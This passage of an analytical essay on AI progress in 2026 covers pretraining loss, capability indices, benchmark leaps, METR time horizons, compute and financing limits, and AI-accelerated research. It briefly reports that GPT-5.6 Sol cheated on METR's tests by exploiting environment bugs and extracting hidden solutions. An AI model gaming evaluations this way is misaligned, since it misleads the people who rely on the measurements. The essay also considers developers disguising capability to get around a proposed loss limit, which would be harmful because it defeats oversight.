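One can instead treat the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as one tenfold increase and assume that every other tenfold increase removes the same share of reducible loss. That share is 19 percent if the floor is 0.6 and 11 percent if it is 0.3.

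| Step | Rule of a third, floor 0.6 | Rule of a third, floor 0.3 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as unit, floor 0.6 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as unit, floor 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

(All entries are tenfold steps of effective compute, rounded separately.)

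The floor matters much less in this second method, which puts the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 between 300-fold and 1,500-fold. The method also predicts a loss of about 0.85 for a model one tenfold step beyond GPT-4, which is where GPT-4.5 seems to lie. The lower estimates also look implausible because the threefold yearly gain from better methods that Forethought cites would have raised effective compute about 50-fold between GPT-4 and late 2026, even if OpenAI had never trained a bigger model.

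The second method still depends on the size of a single step, which outsiders infer from a naming convention. If GPT-4 took five times the compute of GPT-3.5 instead of ten, every figure in the last two columns would shrink by 30 percent. But in all four columns, the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 is the largest, two to three times the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### Loss levels and new abilities

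Pachocki wants people to watch this number because he thinks new abilities appear as it falls. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written-out reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train for that skill and produce its reasoning models. He writes that the models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that one at about 0.76 began to produce important mathematical results.

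He also says it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, went further in a post that Zvi quotes, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Matching abilities to losses afterwards is much easier than predicting them, and four or five matches are too few to establish thresholds. Zvi adds that almost everything about these models has improved over time, so loss would have fallen as mathematics improved even if the lower loss contributed little to the improvement.

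GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, but GPT-5.2 could do far more. By the time of GPT-5, METR's estimate of task length had already risen from 3.5 minutes to 214. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki lists this limitation among the weaknesses of his measure, because written-out reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its base model's loss.

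He answers that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support this, because models with a lower pretraining loss gained more from the same reinforcement learning. On this view, GPT-4's base model already had much of the potential that OpenAI spent the next three years developing, and the drop in loss in 2026 has added potential that later training may not yet have drawn out. The theory is plausible but hard to refute, because a defender can credit any gain from post-training to an ability the base model already had.

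Pachocki also expects each further reduction to matter more as the loss approaches its floor. A reduction of a given size does remove a larger share of the reducible loss near the floor. With a floor of 0.6, the internal model's improvement of 0.029 over GPT-6.2 removes 18 percent of the remaining reducible loss, while the same reduction from GPT-3.5 would have removed less than 8 percent. But OpenAI's data can't show whether a model's usefulness follows that share.

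### Where the gains of 2026 came from

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing some of the research. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Since OpenAI didn't say how much each factor contributed, the published losses can't show whether AI-assisted research has begun to speed up pretraining.

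In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, describe a "remarkable acceleration" in the data. Zvi also takes the data as further evidence that capabilities are improving faster. Loss did fall faster than at any time in the previous three years. But if OpenAI had put off larger pretraining runs while chips were scarce, some of the fall was a one-time gain from adding several years' worth of better methods and extra compute to its base models at once. The internal model's lower loss shows that the improvement hadn't stopped by November, but not how long the pace would last.

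A day after OpenAI's post, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its own base model, MAI-2 Base, which it had tested on the same code with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the result put MAI-2 Base roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In October, Suleyman had made a stronger claim than "the same ballpark." He told employees that Microsoft's base model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Microsoft didn't publish the compute behind either model.

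The hardware allows a rough estimate of the training compute. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained the model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion per token. If each chip delivered about 10^15 operations a second, or about 40 percent of its peak at standard precision, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 1 to 2.5 times the outside estimates for GPT-4, whose loss was 0.094 higher.

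If that estimate is roughly right, better methods and data account for much of Microsoft's improvement over GPT-4, and a developer could reach a loss of 0.82 without an enormous training run. Suleyman's ratio would put GPT-5.6 Sol's base model at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, within the range of estimates for GPT-4.5. Microsoft's result isn't a fully independent check, though, because the company owns a large stake in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology. The two companies may share some of the methods behind these results.

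By the end of November neither Anthropic nor Google had published comparable figures. Zvi called on both to do so. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and he suggested it was silent because securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December. The flat years and the steep fall are therefore known only for OpenAI, and its competitors may have improved their base models more steadily.

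Future loss figures may be harder to interpret, because Pachocki also proposes that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor them better. Until now OpenAI has had an incentive to make its loss as low as possible. Under such a limit, a company would benefit from a model whose loss made it look less capable than it was. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that, but they might struggle to decide whether a new tokenizer, a different training objective or an unusual choice of training data was meant to improve the model or to get around the limit.

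## The models of 2026, a jump or the same trend

OpenAI's base models of 2026 had a much lower loss than those of the previous three years. If the finished models improved accordingly, their capability scores should have risen above the earlier trend. The models most likely to show such a break are Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and the models that followed them that autumn.

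### The trend test

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025. At 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimates of the recent trend, the best model 13 months later should have scored about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. If the pace had doubled when GPT-5 came out, Astra would have scored about 182. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3 in April 2026 lies almost on the straight line between GPT-5 and Astra.

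The test can't detect a small change of pace. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 ran from 147.3 to 156.3, so even if Astra's score is exact, the true rate since then could be from about 10 to 18 points a year. But a plateau and a doubling of the pace are both well outside that range. Gary Marcus, who had called GPT-5 underwhelming, said that Mythos was near the trend too.

By Epoch AI's rough conversion from index points to task length, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 means it can complete tasks a little over ten times as long. Measured this way, the trend produces a tenfold jump about every 13 months without speeding up.

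In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) questions whether anyone can say that progress is steady. He argues that no scale for AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. The ECI takes its units from a logistic curve. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model's rank but bend the straight trend line upwards. This is a good reason not to read "on trend" as "improving by the same amount each year". The test is still useful against predictions that scores would flatten or take off, because those predictions were about the existing scales.

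The releases of November 2026 are too recent for a trend test, but they don't look like a plateau. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | – |
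| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |

In about eleven weeks, OpenAI's best score rose by five points, and its cheaper model matched the September flagship at a sixth of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a different one, "xhigh", and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. The difference in cost may therefore be smaller.

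Despite the new GPT-6.2 Astra's higher scores, Zvi kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. He concluded in *AI #197* that Astra was more intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness".

### A faster pace at Anthropic

The best evidence for an acceleration comes from Anthropic, which computes its own version of the ECI, called AECI, for released and unreleased models. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at about twofold, but Zvi quotes METR as saying that 1.3-fold or threefold wouldn't be a surprise.

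In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay puts Anthropic's new pace at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. OpenAI's own version of the index shows no similar speedup. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts OpenAI's pace since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year.

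Part of the difference may come from where the two companies started. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, accepts that Anthropic sped up but says much of the gain was catching up with the frontier. At 29 points a year against 16.4, Anthropic would gain almost 13 points on OpenAI in a year, which is about ten months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic's best public model led in November by only 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index, though those points aren't the same size as ECI points. The rest of the lead could be in models Anthropic hadn't released. It could also be an artifact of AECI, if Anthropic has tuned its models towards the tests in its own index.

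The scores could also reflect a single jump at Mythos, which belongs to a new family of models above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. According to Zvi, a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace can explain the scores of the public models, but not once the internal models are included. Dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Under that fit, Anthropic still gains about 25 points a year, although the refit is informal and uses few models.

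METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. This makes a one-time jump less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company can put its usual growth in compute into one much larger model. Outsiders can't examine this further because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

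### Why single benchmarks leap

Scores on some individual tests rose far more abruptly than either index. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to Astra's 97.6 percent in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve, the best score was 0.5 percent in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

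The logistic curve behind the ECI shows how a steady rise in ability can produce leaps like these. A model whose ability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, and improving it hardly changes the score. Once its ability approaches that level, the same improvement moves many problems from probable failure to probable success. The steeper the curve's slope, the more abruptly the score rises.

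In the table below, ability rises in equal steps from 148, the best ECI score in July 2025, to Astra's 167. All three tests start at 5 percent. The gentle slope is WeirdML's and the medium slope is ARC-AGI's, both calculated from Epoch AI's figures. The steep slope is chosen to match both results on FrontierMath Tier 4.

| ECI score | Gentle slope | Medium slope | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
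| 152.75 | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| 157.5 | 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 162.25 | 14% | 52% | 89% |
| 167 | 19% | 75% | 98% |

The same 14 months of progress looks modest on one test and very large on another. On the steep test, equal gains in ability add 37 percentage points in one step and only 9 in the last.

This doesn't fully explain the FrontierMath result. The steep curve needs a slope about 1.6 times that of ARC-AGI, and fitting that slope to two results doesn't show that the benchmark has it. Models may instead have improved faster at mathematics than in general. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted.

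Epoch AI also changed the test in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Astra was tested on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50. The correction accounts for little of the rise, although faulty problems can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If 42 percent of correct answers had been marked wrong in 2025, the starting score would have been nearly 9 percent, and the slope needed would fall by less than a tenth.

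The ARC-AGI-3 result is harder to reconcile with a steady rise in general ability. A convenient way to see this is to convert a score p to log-odds, which rise in a straight line when ability does:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

By this measure, the best score rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in late July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent, and to 0.5 in early September. Progress on this test was fast and steady, at about 1.1 a month until late July and 1.0 a month after that. But the ECI rises by only about 1.25 points a month, so general ability alone would explain the result only if ARC-AGI-3 had a slope about four times ARC-AGI's. More likely, models improved much faster at this kind of task than they did overall.

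Scores also depend on the software around the model. The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every developer's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The rise from 0.5 percent in March to 99.9 percent therefore can't be credited to the model alone.

Comparing a model only with its developer's previous release can also exaggerate a leap. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 17.6 to 52.9 percent between releases four weeks apart. If ARC-AGI-2 is about as steep as ARC-AGI, that gain equals about six months of ordinary progress. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 31.1 percent, and the gain over that score equals about three and a half months.

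### Where the time-horizon suite fails

The models of 2026 were too capable for METR's tasks to measure their time horizons precisely, which makes it harder to tell whether they were a jump or continued the same trend. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a 50 percent horizon of "at least 16 hours". To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, but only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model passed three of five such tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

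The estimates had become very uncertain even before Mythos. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This was double the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign of acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that, with such a wide interval, the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR told readers to take the description "extremely noisy" literally.

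GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. Its time horizon is estimated at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats those attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable. The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

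Longer tasks have restored some of the missing range. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues finds that capabilities are still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. The models did much worse on work requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

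### Results ahead of forecast

Two narrower measures showed unexpectedly fast progress. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that results on its cybersecurity tasks had exceeded its earlier trends. Models are strong at such tasks because they involve code and a program can confirm whether an attack worked. The finding is good evidence of an acceleration in cybersecurity but little evidence of one in writing or scientific judgment.

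The other measure is how well models do without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50 percent horizon under this restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimate is right, Astra was several years ahead of that forecast. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the team's tasks, and the plausible range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is above the forecast for 2028. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

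This result fits the fall in base-model loss better than the ECI does. Without written reasoning, a model has to rely on what it can compute while predicting each token, so a better base model should help directly. On most benchmarks, models can reason at length, and years of improvement in reasoning had already raised those scores. The ECI could therefore stay on trend even if more of the gains were coming from pretraining again. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI hasn't published how much pretraining and post-training each contributed to Astra.

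### Open problems in mathematics

OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year. OpenAI writes in its post on loss that important results began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread once the researchers switched to a better base model. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that it says solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They include a result on where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open question in geometry, for one class of objects called CM abelian varieties.

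Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a gap. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Experts have to check those by reading them, and 722 manuscripts are a lot to read.

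An even larger claim followed in November. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier for people to study. The newsletter is a second-hand source for such an extraordinary claim. If the claim is true, AI has helped settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

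None of this gives a rate of progress. An open problem counts as zero until a model solves it, so a modest improvement can produce many results at once, as on a benchmark with a very steep slope. The number of manuscripts also depends on how many problems OpenAI tried and how much test-time compute it used on each. To the extent that the results are correct, they show that models had become able to do new mathematics, which is very hard to reconcile with claims that capability had flattened since GPT-5.

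### Benchmarks and real work

Naam objects that even a correct benchmark trend is weak evidence of how models do on ordinary work. From data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

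We should expect some gap, because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work may finish up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a three- to fourfold difference, much of which could come from the messiness of real work.

He also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update that he draws on, success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. METR's logistic curve turns these figures into rough horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths:

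| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80 percent row supports Naam, but the 50 percent row gives a doubling time close to the roughly four months on METR's chart. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but stayed nearly as unreliable as before on short ones. The calculation is crude, since it fits each curve through only two points and extends it to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, it suggests that much of the dispute is about which success rate matters. A researcher who can quickly check the result may find an agent useful even if it succeeds only half the time, but unattended work requires far higher reliability.

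Benchmarks show the same gap between success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Reporting the longer figure makes the model sound about ten times as capable as reporting the shorter one.

OpenAI's averages also depend heavily on what researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models. The average would rise even with the same model if researchers delegated more monitoring over the year, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour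 research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, METR said that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link to real-world impact was unclear. It defended the measure on the grounds that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. That justifies using horizons to compare models, but not reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of someone's job.

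METR has since tried a measure closer to real research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of time on each further 1 percent of speed. METR let six models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Spending the same $10,000 on human work would still bring a larger improvement. The experiment didn't include Astra or the other models of autumn 2026, which might do considerably better.

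## What the next tenfold increase would take

How soon another tenfold step could come depends on what has to grow tenfold and how fast it is growing. For a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year, the time is:

months for a tenfold rise = 12 / log₁₀ g

If the trend is a doubling time instead, a tenfold rise takes 3.32 doublings.

| What grows tenfold | Assumed growth | Months |
|---|---|---|
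| Training compute | 5 times a year | 17 |
| Training compute | 2.5 times a year | 30 |
| Effective compute | Compute 5 times, methods 3 times | 10 |
| Effective compute | Compute 5 times, methods 6 times | 8 |
| Effective compute | Compute 2.5 times, methods 3 times | 14 |
| Effective compute | Compute 2.5 times, methods 6 times | 10 |
| Task length | Doubling every 4 months | 13 |
| Task length | Doubling every 196 days | 21 |

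Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the fivefold rate for leading language models since 2020. It assumes that developers have kept up this pace since early 2025, when data on closed models became scarce. The 2.5-fold rate is the annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips since 2024. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only while developers take a larger share of the chips or train for longer.

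The figures for effective compute assume that better methods help the largest runs as much as smaller ones, and that methods would keep improving if compute grew more slowly. If some methods help only at large scale, the estimates with slower compute growth are too optimistic. If compute stopped growing, better methods alone would take 25 months to produce a tenfold increase in effective compute at the threefold rate, and 15 months at the sixfold rate.

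The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the length of METR software tasks that models can complete with 50 percent success doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At 80 percent success, the rough doubling time of 19 months from OpenAI's internal data would put a tenfold rise in task length more than five years away.

### The chips for the next run

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The usual figure for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, which fits leaked data described by Transformer. Those data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip ran at a third of its peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in that time.

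Compute therefore grew 25-fold in the 28 months between the two releases, or about fourfold a year. If GPT-4 instead took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, growth was 2.7-fold a year.

Nobody has published a training compute figure for the closed models of 2026. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it shortlisted some by their benchmark scores, and several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Scores can help find big models, but testing whether more compute raised the scores would be circular if the compute estimates came from those same scores.

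The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the former xAI. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100 chips or the equivalent. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. With the same assumptions as for GPT-4.5 (40 percent of peak speed and $2 an hour for each H100), future runs would look like this:

| Training run | FLOP | Days on all of Colossus 2 | Days on all of Hyperion | Rental cost |
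|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 10 | 4 | $0.7 billion |
| 10 times larger | 5 × 10^27 | 96 | 39 | $7 billion |
| 100 times larger | 5 × 10^28 | 965 | 391 | $69 billion |

SpaceXAI could complete a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about three months if it used every chip at Colossus 2, but it rents part of the site to Anthropic. Other developers also have plenty of chips, and they can spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

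If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, a run of this size would be expected in December 2026. The limited evidence suggests that runs are smaller than that. Training the base models of Microsoft's MAI-2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a roughly estimated 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither figure includes post-training.

Text may limit the next increase more than chips do. A developer using 5 × 10^27 FLOP for a training run would probably have to repeat or rewrite some public text, unless it put much of the compute into reinforcement learning.

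The tenfold step after that would need data centres that don't exist yet. Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a developer hoping to start a training run of that size in 2029 would have to begin construction by 2027.

Longer training runs can make up the difference only for a while. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, gives Epoch AI's breakdown of past growth in training compute: 1.7 times a year from more chips, 1.5 from longer runs and 1.4 from faster chips. Together these multiply to 3.6 times a year. Without longer runs, the rate is 2.4, close to the slower rate in the first table. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a year as a soft limit on a run's length. Beyond that, a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. But Microsoft trained MAI-2 Base in 38 days,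 so some developers haven't come close to the limit.

### Whether money or power will halt it

Leading developers can afford to spend $7 billion on one training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

Lenders have also been willing to fund expansion up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. For most of the money for chips, the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75. The rate was higher partly because they would be repaid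 later than the others. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

Borrowing on this scale makes a sudden stop more likely if revenue disappoints. According to Inc. Russia, citing a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to compute over about ten years and must pay some 80 percent of it whether or not it uses the capacity. The commitment averages about $52 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of over $65 billion in July 2026. Anthropic can afford this if its revenue holds up, but it couldn't easily cut its spending if customers left.

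The stronger financial argument applies to the years after the next step. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had grown its compute fourfold a year, faster than the world total grew, by taking a larger share.

In Epoch AI's example, two companies together start with 20 percent of the total and grow fourfold a year, while the total grows threefold. They reach about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI's November figures put the total's growth at 2.6-fold a year, which would shorten this to a little over three years. After that, the companies can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

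Spending would then have to rise 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold annual growth, because a dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance each year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts $156.1 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 and projects over $1 trillion for 2027. At that rate, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, or around 7 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

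OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts more than 10 in 2027. Colossus 2 draws close to a gigawatt, so ten times its computing capacity would need about 10 gigawatts with today's chips. According to Heffernan, energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, which would reduce this to about 5 gigawatts after two and a half years. A single training run would then need more than twice the power that all of OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025.

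Customers compete for the same chips. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. Developers also need chips that generate text quickly for reinforcement learning. The iXBT article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI expects slower growth. By its model, Nvidia's newest chips at the time had eight times the capacity of the previous generation, and the next generation will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of those chips.

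The need for more money and power therefore gives little reason to expect the next tenfold increase in training compute to fail, but good reason to expect the one after it to take longer than 17 months. Even then, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall", because companies can keep training better models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Whether AI will speed up its own development

AI systems that do AI research could shorten the wait by finding better methods faster. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's finding that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. At 29 index points a year, Anthropic would need about 7 months to gain the 17 points that correspond to tenfold longer tasks, compared with 13 or 14 months at the earlier pace.

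METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR thought none of them could explain why it lasted.

A one-time doubling of the pace would be important, but many forecasts assume something stronger, in which each gain speeds up the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their basic model, the condition is:

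e₁ + e₂e₃ > 1

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. e₁ is how much the rate of improvement in algorithms changes as the algorithms get better. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find. e₂ is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable, and e₃ is how much the models' capability rises as algorithms improve.

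Using data available in September 2026, the team calculated that each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. It roughly estimated that each point has actually added 9 percent since coding agents arrived. Over 17 points, which correspond to tenfold longer tasks, productivity would have to rise about tenfold to meet the threshold, but at 9 percent a point it would rise only about fourfold. The team adds that the gain per point has been growing, so progress could cross the threshold soon.

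METR's later result doesn't settle whether that has happened. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. If each improvement leads to a further one 0.6 times as large, the total effect levels off at 2.5 times the original. If the factor is above 1, the effect keeps compounding. According to the paper, research could cross this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be fast without crossing it.

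Naam objects that agents inside Google and OpenAI reliably complete only 9- to 16-minute tasks, so they are far from replacing researchers. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The redactions in METR's report make such spending hard to check.

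Other evidence supports part of Naam's objection. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped Epoch's index. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

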